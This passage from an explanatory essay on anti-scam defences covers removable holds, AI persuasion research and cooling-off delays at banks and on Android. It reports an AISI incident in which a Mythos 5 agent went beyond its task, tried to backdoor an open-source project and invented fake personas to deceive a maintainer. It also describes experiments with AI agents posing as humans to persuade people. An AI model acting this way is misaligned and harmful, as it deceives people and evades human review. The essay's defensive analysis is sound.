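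To do this, the guardian has to read messages from people who never agreed to have them read. If it reads them on the phone itself and keeps nothing, the loss of privacy is fairly small. The warning would be more useful if the guardian could connect the invitation with an unusual payment six months later, but then it would have to keep a record of whom Maureen met and when they moved to another channel.

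A guardian can also cover several channels. End-to-end encryption prevents anyone between the sender and recipient from reading a message, so the guardian would have to read it on Maureen's device. This option intrudes most on her privacy, because the guardian, and anyone who took control of it, would see her conversations with friends, relatives and perhaps her doctor. The guardian would still miss conversations on a landline or a second phone.

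Institutions can extend coverage by sharing data instead. In a Singapore trial, the police gave selected banks the numbers of accounts linked to scams and details of their holders. For every account on the list, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported. The government has proposed a law to support wider sharing, including with cryptocurrency firms, online services and telephone companies. This doesn't require anyone to read Maureen's messages, but it circulates the names and account details of people who may not have been convicted of anything.

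Linking channels can also be inconvenient. Estonia considered blocking people from entering their PINs for Smart-ID, a digital identity service, during a phone call. ERR News reports that the feature was ready but was dropped because customers preferred convenience. Smart-ID's creator gave the example of friends on a group call who decide to buy tickets together and then can't pay without hanging up.

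The third option is to slow the exit. This is hard to do with a conversation, since Maureen can read out her phone number in a second. It is easier with money, because a bank can delay a large cash withdrawal or a transfer to a cryptocurrency exchange. The Singapore police are also working with gold dealers and banks to train front-line staff to intervene.

A bank can hold back money without reading any messages, but staff who intervene usually have to ask what the money is for. To check a story like the Estonian customers' one about medical treatment, a cashier has to ask about the customer's health, and an honest customer would have to discuss an illness to get at her own savings. A fixed delay with no questions would protect her privacy better, but she would have to wait even if she needed the money urgently.

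Friction probably does more good when people move money than when they move conversations. People often move a chat to another app for innocent reasons, but they seldom withdraw their savings to buy gold, so a delay on large withdrawals would interrupt far fewer legitimate plans. For Maureen, this would mean extending her 24-hour hold to large cash withdrawals. Her bank would have to impose the hold, because a guardian on her phone can't stop a cashier from handing her the money.

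## If the user can undo a defence, has the argument only moved to the off switch?

Maureen's bank could refuse to lift a hold on large cash withdrawals, but she can still undo every protection she set up herself. A sceptic would say that this makes those protections nearly worthless, because a scammer who can persuade her to send £5,000 to a stranger can also persuade her to turn off the 24-hour hold first. He only has to add one sentence to his script, and he has plenty of reasons to offer her. On this view, her safety still depends on whether she believes him, and the hold only moves that decision from the payment to the off switch, where he can expect to persuade her again.

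Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, discuss a more general form of this argument. The main objection to duplicate defences is that an attacker who can defeat one "will have no trouble defeating two copies of the same". They reply that this depends on how he defeats the first. If he has to guess a separate password for each of several servers, every extra server adds to his work. If he finds a flaw that all the servers share, the extra servers add almost none. Persuasion could resemble either case. An attacker who needs a fresh argument for each request has more work to do when there are two. But if Maureen has come to trust him, her trust acts as a shared flaw, and the second request adds almost no work.

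In an online discussion about installing Android apps from outside Google's store, one commenter put the argument more bluntly, claiming that scammers will coerce other people into using any route meant for advanced users. (The source for this claim is a reply by a forum user called 0xDEAFBEAD, who disagreed with it.) Forsythe, writing for Google, also thinks such a route can be safe enough with the right friction, but he gives no figure for how many coached victims the friction stops. Hackaday's *Google Unveils New Process for Installing Unverified Android Apps* (2026) raises a different objection, that scammers will buy developer accounts that Google has already verified. A harder unlock path wouldn't prevent this displacement, because the victim would no longer need to unlock anything.

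A second contest adds less protection the more often the same people lose both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes this point about techniques for keeping AI systems safe. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all ten will fail at once one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, using ten is no safer than using one. Maureen's two decisions probably fall between these extremes.

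### An attacker who has to win twice

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in ten is easily persuaded and agrees to any given request from an attacker with probability 0.9. Everyone else agrees with probability 0.1. A person's earlier answers don't change her chance of agreeing to the next request.

Without a hold, the attacker has to get a person to agree only once, to the payment. He succeeds with 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the people he tries.

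With a hold that the user can remove, he has to persuade the user twice, and he succeeds 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 9% of the time. Squaring 18% would give only 3.2%, which is too low because the two outcomes aren't independent across the population. Half of the people who agree to remove the hold come from the easily persuaded tenth, so as a group they are more likely than average to agree again.

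| Invented population | Share of people | Agree to one request | Agree to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily persuaded | 10% | 90% | 81% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| Everyone together | 100% | 18% | 9% |

Littlewood and Strigini give the general formula, which they apply to two intrusion detectors that may miss the same attack. In terms of requests, it is

*P*(both succeed) = *Q*₁ × *Q*₂ + cov(*p*₁, *p*₂).

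*Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the average success rates of the two requests, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are a particular person's chances of agreeing to each. The last term is the covariance of *p*₁ and *p*₂, which is positive if people likely to agree to one request are also likely to agree to the other. In the example, the product *Q*₁*Q*₂ is 3.24% and the covariance is 5.76%, so almost two-thirds of the attacker's remaining success comes from the same people being vulnerable to both requests.

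Halving the number of victims is a large benefit for a defence that anyone can switch off. Among 1,000 people the attacker targets, 90 lose money instead of 180. But most of the benefit goes to the 900 who were already hard to persuade, among whom the number of victims falls from 90 to 9. Among the 100 who are easily persuaded, it falls only from 90 to 81, so they make up nine-tenths of the remaining victims. The sceptic's objection is therefore nearly right for the people who most need protection, even though the defence spares most of the other victims.

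He is also nearly right about very persuasive attackers. If an attacker wins 95% of the time at each step with any target, the removable hold lowers the attacker's success rate only from 95% to about 90%. So even if a removable defence works well against today's human scammers, we can infer little about its value against an AI system that almost always wins.

The model may also overstate how well the defence works, because people don't always make the second decision independently of the first. Agreeing to one request can make them more likely to agree to the next, and the same story can justify both. If Maureen believes that a refund requires her to send a matching deposit today, she already has a reason both to remove the hold and to pay. In the worst case, everyone who would have paid also agrees to remove the hold, and the attacker's success rate stays at 18%. It can't rise above that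 unless having the hold makes people less careful.

### Do the same people give in repeatedly?

Simulated phishing campaigns, in which an employer sends its staff harmless imitation scams, give some idea of how strong the overlap is. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns that a large university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one lure clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't. The same people do tend to give in again, but much less consistently than in the invented population, where the equivalent figures are 50% and 11%.

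The earlier click may explain part of the gap by forming a habit, and lasting differences between employees may also explain part of it. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of the repeat clicking to lasting differences. They estimate that the click, together with the training page it triggered, raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The top of that range would explain about two-thirds of the raw gap, so the split between the two causes is less certain than their summary suggests.

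*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a similar test, in which a company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. 32.1% clicked at least once and 9.8% at least twice. If all employees had been equally likely to click, about 7% would have clicked at least twice. Repeat clicking was therefore only somewhat more common than would be expected by chance, and some of the excess arose because the experiment showed warnings on the emails to only two-thirds of the employees.

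Vulnerability can also be temporary. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during onboarding periods but about 25% of successful phishing interactions. They were roughly three times as likely as their colleagues to be caught, presumably because they didn't yet know what a normal message from their employer looked like. Overall, about 70% of people who fell for one lure didn't fall for another.

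These figures are encouraging, but they probably understate the overlap in a real attack on someone's settings. The university's campaigns were almost three months apart on average, and each used a separate lure. A caller who wants Maureen to remove her hold and then pay makes both requests within minutes, while she is in the same state of mind and believes the same story. Hydari and colleagues found that repeat clicking was stronger when successive lures used similar persuasion cues, which suggests the overlap grows as the two requests become more alike.

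### What could make the second contest different

If similar requests catch the same people, a designer should make the request to loosen a setting as different as possible from the request for money. Littlewood and Strigini call a version of this idea "tailored diversity", in which each layer of a defence is especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others.

An unlock path that stops alert users but not confused ones adds very little protection. In the invented population, halving the chance that the easily persuaded agree to remove the hold, from 0.9 to 0.45, would reduce the attacker's overall success from 9% to about 5%. Halving the chance for everyone else, from 0.1 to 0.05, would reduce it only to about 8.6%.

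One difference is that requests to loosen a setting are rare and easy to recognise. A guardian can always recognise Maureen's request to shorten her hold and can have a response ready. Even a response she can ignore may help. In *Phishing in Organizations*, employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while equally large groups who saw a short or a detailed warning clicked 1,427 and 1,289 times. The detailed warning was not significantly better than the short one.

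Warnings can work in live conversation too. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without the interface. In an earlier pilot, the 12 participants responded best to short tags beside the messages and mostly ignored a panel with a full list of tactics. A guardian asked to loosen a setting should probably also state the risk in a line or two.

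This advantage depends on Maureen understanding what she is about to give up, so "Payments to people you have never paid will leave at once" is a better label for the switch than "Disable transfer hold". Small technical requests can be easier to grant than payments, and in that case an attacker will have less trouble getting the setting loosened than getting a payment approved. If the easily persuaded agreed to loosen it 95% of the time and everyone else half the time, the attacker in the example would succeed with 13% of people, not much below the original 18%.

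The tests of warnings were also easier than real use would be, because a phishing email can't respond to a warning and keep persuading the user, as a caller or an AI system can. MIT Sloan quotes Steven Randazzo, a visiting researcher at Harvard, on "persuasion bombing", in which a language model argues for its own output with escalating rhetoric until the human checking it is convinced or worn down. Tests of AI guardians have mostly measured whether people follow the guardian's advice, not whether they keep the guardian switched on. The adversary that Wachowiak and colleagues tested on people never had the goal of getting the warden switched off, so the warden's success there doesn't answer the objection that the argument only moves to the off switch.

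Changing a setting, unlike changing one's mind, also leaves a record. The guardian can log the request and report it to a bank or a relative. This helps only if someone reads the report before the money leaves and can act on it. The report also has to go out automatically, because few people report attacks themselves. Hydari and colleagues found that employees reported only 5.6% of simulated phishing emails, and much of the reporting came from the same people. Those who had reported one email reported the next 42.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for the rest. Removing the hold must not also turn off the log, or an attacker could get rid of both with a single request.

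Guardians can also change the conditions under which the user decides, for example by delaying her request so that she has time away from the attacker. Android's procedure for unverified apps includes restarting the phone, which ends any call or remote session on it. The attacker can call back, and he may never lose contact with a victim who also has a landline, but a victim with only one phone has at least a moment to think without him on the line.

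Another way is to involve someone else. 0xDEAFBEAD suggested a visual puzzle that users must solve before installing outside apps, on a screen that blocks calls and screenshots. To solve it for the victim, a scammer would have to send her to a friend with a camera, and the friend might ask what was going on. Another user replied that this would be terrible for people with disabilities. The idea also fails if the victim has a second device, as its inventor admitted, or if the person she asks is part of the scam. Still, it targets the right group, because a friend who has never spoken to the caller may save someone who believes everything he tells her.

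The guardian could also offer Maureen a smaller change than the one she asked for. When an honest coding assistant in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment asked for access to a folder, users with a warden typically offered specific files instead of refusing. Similarly, a guardian could release one payment and keep the hold on the rest. This would limit the damage only if the guardian also capped the amount, since a fraudster needs only one payment.

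### The request as an alarm

When a user asks to use the off switch, the guardian learns, before the money leaves, that something unusual is happening. This is true even if every such request succeeds. The relocation argument leaves out this warning because it covers the off switch only as an obstacle.

Suppose a guardian has 100,000 users. In a year, attackers talk 1,000 of them into asking to loosen a setting, and another 5,000 make the same request for their own reasons, such as buying a car or paying a new landlord. One request in six is then part of an attack. These numbers are invented, and the real ratio could be much higher or lower.

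An ordinary payment is a far weaker sign of an attack than a loosened setting. If the same 100,000 people make 20 million payments a year and 1,000 are fraudulent, only one payment in 20,000 is part of an attack. A bank can't phone customers about every payment, but it might manage 6,000 calls a year about loosened settings, or about 115 a week. If the calls stopped half of the attacks, the bank would make 12 calls for each attack it prevented.

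A removable protection, such as a hold on payments, has some value even for a person who always gives in. Her payment alone would look like millions of others, but few people ask to have a hold loosened, so her request can serve as an alarm. This only helps if somebody responds to the request, rather than the guardian loosening the setting immediately and storing the request in a log that nobody reads.

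The response to the alarm should also be restrained, because five out of six people who set it off are doing nothing wrong. It seems reasonable to call them or ask a few questions, but not to treat every request as fraud. The alarm won't go off if the attacker leaves Maureen's settings alone and instead moves her to another app or persuades her to hand over cash.

A guardian's provider could estimate its own ratio by contacting a random sample of people a month after they loosened a setting and asking what happened. Some victims wouldn't yet know they had been deceived, so the first estimates would probably be too low.

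### When attackers imitate ordinary requests

Attackers will try to make their victims' requests look normal. This weakens the alarm less than one might expect, because the one-in-six figure depends only on how many requests of each kind there are, not on how they look.

By imitating honest requests, attackers can stop the guardian from picking out a group in which attacks are more common than the overall one in six. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 attack requests come during or soon after a call from an unknown number, but only 200 of the 5,000 honest ones do. Three-quarters of the requests that follow such a call are then attacks, compared with one in 13 of the others, so the guardian could check the first group carefully and the second lightly. If attackers learned of this and told their victims to hang up and make the change the next morning, all 1,000 attacks would be in the second group.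 About one in six requests in that group would then be an attack, and a guardian that still checked it lightly would miss nearly all of them.

However, imitation puts the attacker at a disadvantage. If a caller hangs up and stops insisting on speed in order to look ordinary, his victim has an evening to mention the call to her daughter. An attacker who has spent months winning her trust gives up much less, since he was never in a hurry.

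Checks on facts that the victim can't misreport, such as whether a call is in progress, should be harder to defeat than questions. Android's procedure asks users to confirm that nobody is coaching them, but a caller can tell the victim to say no. If the guardian asks for a reason, the caller can supply a common one, such as a house deposit. An AI attacker that held thousands of these conversations could in principle learn which reasons and times of day led to the fewest checks.

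The alarm can also fail without any effort from attackers, if too many people loosen their settings for good reasons. If honest requests rose from 5,000 to 50,000 a year, only one request in 51 would be an attack, and the provider would probably stop following them up. This could easily happen with a strict guardian. Android's Advanced Protection, for example, is an optional mode that turns on several strong protections. It blocks apps from unknown sources and may break some websites, according to *Google’s Advanced Protection Arrives on Android* (2025) by EFF, a digital rights group. EFF also warns that some call-screening and scam-detection features may flag legitimate calls.

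EFF still considers the mode worth trying because it is easy to turn on and off. For many people, the only realistic alternative to a protection they can undo is none at all, so making the off switch too forbidding could drive away more users than it saves. A provider can keep the switch and still treat requests to loosen settings as a useful warning sign. To do this, it can count which settings people most often loosen for honest reasons and make those less strict from the start. If thousands of users like Maureen shorten their holds every December to pay for presents, a hold that ignores small payments would annoy fewer of them, and the remaining requests would be more likely to mean trouble.

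## How persuasive and how patient can an AI attacker be?

The value of a protection that Maureen can remove depends largely on how likely an attacker is to persuade her each time he asks, and on how much it costs him to keep deceiving her. Researchers have measured how well AI systems change opinions and raise small donations, but they have hardly studied whether these systems can persuade people to switch off protective settings. There is less evidence on cost, and some of it is several years old.

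### Chatbots against debaters and fundraisers

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

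The human persuaders included members of the public, the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. They also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
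|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Most of the debaters came back for a second round after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They did not improve significantly, and the AI kept a lead of 4.1 points. A yes-or-no measure is closer to Maureen's situation. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% of those who talked with an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of humans.

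In the fourth experiment, after a conversation about Save the Children, people could give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Those who had talked with the AI gave 21.3p more on average than the control group, and those who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The AI therefore raised donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

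But much of that gap came from larger donations. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. This difference is probably the better guide to an attack on settings, because Maureen's choice about removing her hold is also a yes-or-no one.

### Where the advantage comes from

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems lost their lead over the coached debaters.

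The extra words let the AI make more factual claims, about 37 per conversation, compared with 12 when it was slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a partner's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much people felt the partner had lied. An attacker with a false story may therefore be at little disadvantage, although a wrong statistic about housing policy is quite different from an invented bank employee.

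This suggests a structural defence that would be easy to build. Maureen's guardian could limit how much and how quickly a new contact can write to her. But the limit would remove only the AI's lead over experts, and an attacker as persuasive as a coached champion debater would still be a serious problem.

An AI attacker might also tailor its story to what it knows about her, though the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects.

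### Are settings like opinions?

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect. They also couldn't detect any effect on a new decision about donating.

This would disappoint a political campaign, but it might not matter to an attacker. Maureen only has to believe his story for the few seconds it takes to remove her hold. The hold then stays off after she stops believing him, unless the guardian restores it automatically.

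In other ways the experiments probably make persuasion look easier than it would be against Maureen. Participants lost nothing by changing an opinion about policy, and very little by giving away part of a £1 bonus. They had also signed up for paid conversations, while Maureen can stop replying. On the other hand, their partners were strangers, whereas an attacker could spend months befriending Maureen first. The conversations were all in text, so they provide little evidence about phone calls.

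The experiment closest to an attack on settings is much smaller. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to set up a Windows work laptop with help from a security chatbot. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks and deliberately bad advice on the last two, such as to turn off the automatic screen lock or leave the disk unencrypted. Eight participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it.

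These results are less alarming than they look, because participants were told to ask the chatbot and act on its advice. They had no internet access to check what it said, and the laptop was a virtual machine that they would never use again. They generally accepted a recommendation to run several antivirus programs at once, because the false justification matched what they already thought. They trusted the advice on encryption and screen locks least, because it conflicted with their knowledge and intuition. An attacker may therefore do better with a change that sounds like extra security than with one that obviously reduces it.

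The chatbot in this experiment was also the participants' adviser, so the results apply more to a guardian that someone has tampered with than to a stranger who contacts Maureen. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, in which 303 people worked with an AI agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. A compromised guardian would therefore be hard to spot, although failing to notice an attack is different from agreeing to a request.

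### A week of messages

Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations lasted minutes, while romance scams can last months. Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed the scam insiders, also ran a week-long experiment. They asked 22 people to chat on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day with each of two partners. They told participants that both partners were human, but one was an AI agent. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

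About ten participants (46%) installed the app for the AI agent, and about four (18%) did so for the human. Participants also reported more emotional trust in the AI agent than in the human, and sent it 70–80% of their messages.

The agent used two models that are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and software that made it seem human. Each morning the software wrote a new prompt containing the agent's persona, its aims for the day, summaries of the previous days and the last 20 messages. The software also split long replies into bursts, added small typing errors and waited some minutes before answering. If a conversation went quiet, another model predicted whether a friendly message would be welcome. The agent still made mistakes such as forgetting a participant's name, but people accepted excuses like being forgetful.

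The AI's messages were meant to be 10–30 words long, so it can't have won by flooding people with facts as the AI debaters did. Participants described it as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". An AI attacker that has to pass for a human friend must reply more slowly than it could, but it can still be more attentive than a person with other things to do.

The comparison with human scammers is weak, though. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who lacked real scammers' experience and faced no punishment for missing a quota. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some people may have preferred the productivity tool. With so few participants, chance could also explain the gap, depending on how many installed both apps. The experiment shows that an AI agent could keep up a friendship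 for a week and then get a request granted, but not that it would outperform a professional scammer.

Asking the other person whether they were an AI would not have helped. Gressel and colleagues asked models from three companies, all using the same persona, and the models denied being an AI every time.

### What it costs to keep going

*Artificial Influence* (2023), an early paper on AI persuasion, argued that AI systems have an advantage in "unlimited social stamina". It also pointed out that they can often talk to people more cheaply than a human can.

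The most concrete estimate of the price comes from *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), which describes a system that makes fraudulent phone calls without a human operator. Each call cost the researchers $0.59, and they estimated that an attacker would pay about $0.39, whether or not the call succeeded. The synthetic voice accounted for 72% of that. At $0.39 a call, an attacker could ring Maureen every day for two months for about $23, assuming calls of the same length.

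According to *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), the most time-consuming part of personalised written fraud is researching the victim. If software does the research, a personalised email takes the attacker little more time than a mass mailing.

Many cheap attempts can make up for a low chance of success on each one. Suppose each call to Maureen had a 5% chance of getting her to loosen a setting, independent of earlier calls. The chance that at least one of twenty calls succeeds would then be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the calls would cost less than $8 in total. Real calls aren't independent, because someone who has refused ten times is likely to refuse again and may block the number. Even so, a success rate measured in a single conversation can badly understate the danger from an attacker who can afford to keep trying.

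Criminals do not yet find AI cheaper in every case. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to a model. This can be true even at 39 cents a phone call, because the workers are often captives and each may handle dozens of conversations at once.

The scam companies were using AI to help those workers instead. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. The companies handed the victim to a senior human specialist when it was time to take the money, and Gressel and colleagues expect them to continue this.

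So patient attackers already exist, and their patience doesn't come from AI. AI may matter more to criminals who don't have a compound of captive workers. In one company division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust. A small group that could automate those conversations could operate without most of those workers and without a building that police could raid.

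Besides persuading the victim, a scammer has to carry out practical steps, such as logging in to the victim's bank and making a transfer. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) tested whether AI agents could carry out these steps, and deliberately left persuasion out. The cost of a call also excludes other expenses, such as accounts to receive the money.

### An AI agent and a suspicious student

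In July 2026, an AI agent tried to persuade a real gatekeeper to let it through. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents with open internet access on a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

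In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a public software project. The project's maintainer had to approve the change before it could take effect, and the agent created fake identities to press for approval. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), it kept trying for 34 hours.

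A computer science student, Sinan Can Demir, noticed the code and posted a public warning. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, which carries a Reuters report, describes how the agent insisted that the change was harmless, then returned under a second name, posing as a German engineer who agreed with the first account. Demir said the replies made him "second-guess" whether he was wrongly accusing someone. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help examine it. The code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

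The agent's arguments were good enough to raise doubts in someone who was right. A test that didn't depend on anyone's word saved Demir. For Maureen, the equivalent would be ringing her bank herself. The invented engineer also shows how easily an AI attacker can fake a second opinion. The fake investment groups in Singapore use several supposed members for the same purpose, and one AI system could play all of them.

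This case does not show how often such an attack would succeed. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could finish only by going beyond the task. AISI is also unsure whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic said the test conditions were deliberately permissive and did not represent any of its production models, according to Marchandon, Satter and O'Hare in *Comment un étudiant texan a dénoncé une tentative de piratage*. But nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, as a criminal would.

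### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have measured how often an AI system can persuade people to disable a guardian. Such an experiment would need people to live with a guardian on their own phones for some weeks, long enough to experience both its benefits and its false alarms. The researchers would then randomly assign them to hear from an AI system, a trained human, a fixed written message or nobody. The last group is necessary because some people will loosen a setting for their own reasons.

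The main outcome should be whether participants actually change the setting, since what people say they would do is a poor substitute. *ConGISATA* (2026) offers a precedent for measuring this safely. It used simulated permission requests on phones, including a calculator's request for camera access. A guardian built for research could also show the protection as switched off while leaving it on, so that a real scammer couldn't take advantage of the study.

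The persuader should also make a second, harmless request that stands in for the payment, to show how far the same people give in to both requests. Some participants should get a single conversation and others several weeks of contact, with a record of what each attempt cost. The study needs this comparison to measure patience as well as persuasiveness.

All this would take far more than 15 or 22 participants. If 10% of participants loosened the setting for a human and 18% did so for an AI system, the researchers would need about 300 people in each of those groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need even more to learn about the most easily persuaded people, who may be only a small part of any sample.

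## How do delays on loosening a setting work, and what do they stop?

By delaying a change, a guardian can leave Maureen in charge of her settings and still prevent a caller from getting one changed during the call. The usual rule is asymmetric. A request to tighten a setting takes effect at once, but a request to loosen it takes effect only after a cooling-off delay.

### The asymmetric rule

Suppose Maureen's guardian has a 24-hour cooling-off delay on all her settings. At 10 a.m. on Monday she asks to cut her payment hold from 24 hours to one. The guardian records the request but leaves the hold at 24 hours until 10 a.m. on Tuesday, and she can cancel the request before then. If she asks on Monday afternoon for a 48-hour hold instead, the longer hold applies immediately and the earlier request lapses.

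The rule delays loosening a setting but not tightening it, because loosening one by mistake can do more harm. If Maureen tightens a setting needlessly, a payment arrives late, but if she loosens one because somebody deceived her, she may lose her savings. She may also need to tighten a setting quickly, for example if she realises halfway through a call that the caller is lying.

With this rule, a fraudster who wants a single payment gains nothing by asking Maureen to remove her hold. He would have to wait 24 hours for the hold to go, and the payment would have left her account in the same time if he had asked for it directly. He benefits only if he wants further payments to new accounts later. If the delay on her settings were only 12 hours, removing the hold first would save him half a day. So the delay on loosening a hold should be at least as long as the hold itself. The delay also has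 to cover requests to shorten it, or Maureen could remove it in seconds.

### Twelve hours at the bank

DBS, Singapore's largest bank, introduced waits of this kind on 7 March 2026. According to CNA's *DBS to impose 12-hour cooling period for raising daily transfer limits*, online customers must wait 12 hours when they add a payee, raise a daily transfer limit or change their contact details. DBS's *Cooling Period for selected digibank transactions* adds that a lower limit takes effect immediately and cancels any pending increase. A new request for an increase replaces the old one and restarts the 12 hours. Customers can't opt out, but they can keep paying existing payees within their current limits.

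Delaying a change of phone number is useful because DBS sends one-time passwords and alerts about pending changes to the contact details it already has. If a new number took effect immediately, an attacker could get the number changed first and then receive the alerts about every other change. A guardian should therefore count a change as loosening if it affects who hears about later changes, even if every limit stays the same.

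OCBC and UOB, the other two large Singapore banks, already had waits of about the same length. Standard Chartered's *New security measures for your digital banking transactions* lists 12-hour waits for contact details from 3 August 2026, and for payees and higher limits from 13 September. In Malaysia, Maybank's *Transaction Limit Cooling-Off Period* describes a 12-hour wait for higher limits, during which worried customers can call a hotline or use a "Kill Switch" to block their online accounts.

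These banks mainly had unauthorised changes in mind. DBS tells customers to report any request they didn't make. This works well against a thief who has Maureen's password, because she first learns of the request from the alert. If a caller has persuaded her to make the request, she learns nothing new from the alert. The delay can still protect her, but only if something changes her mind before it ends. An alert written for persuaded customers would ask whether anyone had told them to make the change. It might help more a few hours after the request, when the caller may have gone, than in the first minute.

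A 12-hour delay can also pass without Maureen speaking to anyone. If she asks for a higher limit at 8 p.m., it takes effect at 8 a.m., and she and her daughter will have been asleep for most of that time. A 24-hour delay includes a full day of waking hours whenever it starts.

A DBS customer who needs to make a larger transfer sooner can do it at a branch counter. This exception seems sensible because the customer has to talk to an employee instead of waiting. It isn't a complete safeguard, as the Estonian banks found when customers arrived with prepared stories about medical treatment.

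### Android's one-day wait

Google has applied a longer delay to a riskier change. It is starting to require app developers to verify their identity and register their apps, to make it harder for criminals to return under another name after Google removes their malicious apps. Users who still want apps from unverified developers have to complete what Google calls the "advanced flow". Google's *Frequently asked questions* gives the purpose of each step.

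1. The user turns on developer mode, a menu of technical options that is normally hidden. TechRepublic's *Google Tightens Android Sideloading* (2026) explains that this involves tapping the phone's build number seven times. Google wants to prevent accidental changes and the one-tap bypasses that suit a scammer in a hurry.
2. She switches on the option for unverified apps, enters her screen lock and confirms that nobody is coaching her. This is meant to make her consider whether someone is talking her into it.
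3. She restarts the phone, which cuts off any call or remote session through which a scammer might be watching.
4. She waits 24 hours. Google says this breaks the sense of urgency and gives her time to check the caller's story independently.
5. She comes back to the setting, proves with her fingerprint, face or PIN that she is the phone's owner, and allows unverified apps for seven days or indefinitely.

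The 24-hour wait provides most of the protection, because a caller can get his victim past the coaching question and the restart but can't shorten the wait. Android Authority's *You may hate Android’s new 24-hour sideloading rule, but I love it* (2026), an opinion column, points out that a delay forces scammers to keep a scam going for longer, which makes it more expensive and difficult.

What happens after the wait may matter nearly as much as the wait itself. At DBS, a higher limit takes effect automatically after 12 hours, whereas on Android nothing changes unless the user returns and asks again. A victim who has become doubtful or lost interest is therefore safe on Android without having to cancel anything, while a DBS customer has to act to protect herself. The second request on Android also means that an attacker has to persuade the victim again a day later, when she may be in a different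 mood.

Seven days would be a better default than "indefinitely" because the protection comes back automatically. If a user picks "indefinitely", the next scammer only has to get them past a warning with an "Install anyway" button, much like the one-click button that Microsoft removed from Office. The columnist expects enthusiasts to complete the procedure once, when they set up a new phone, then forget about it. That is probably a small risk for the enthusiasts themselves, but a bigger one if a helpful nephew does the same on Maureen's phone.

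The asymmetric rule can also annoy people who tighten a setting by accident, because they then have to wait to undo the mistake. Google's solution is a short grace period. According to Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026), a user who has completed the procedure and then turns the permission off has ten minutes to turn it back on without another wait. An attacker gains nothing from this, since it works only on phones where the permission was already on.

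The procedure also covers updates. An unregistered app already on the phone can't update normally if the permission is off. Mishaal Rahman, who manages Google's relations with the Android community, explained that an app installed before the rules took effect could later receive a malicious update.

### Where Android's wait doesn't yet apply

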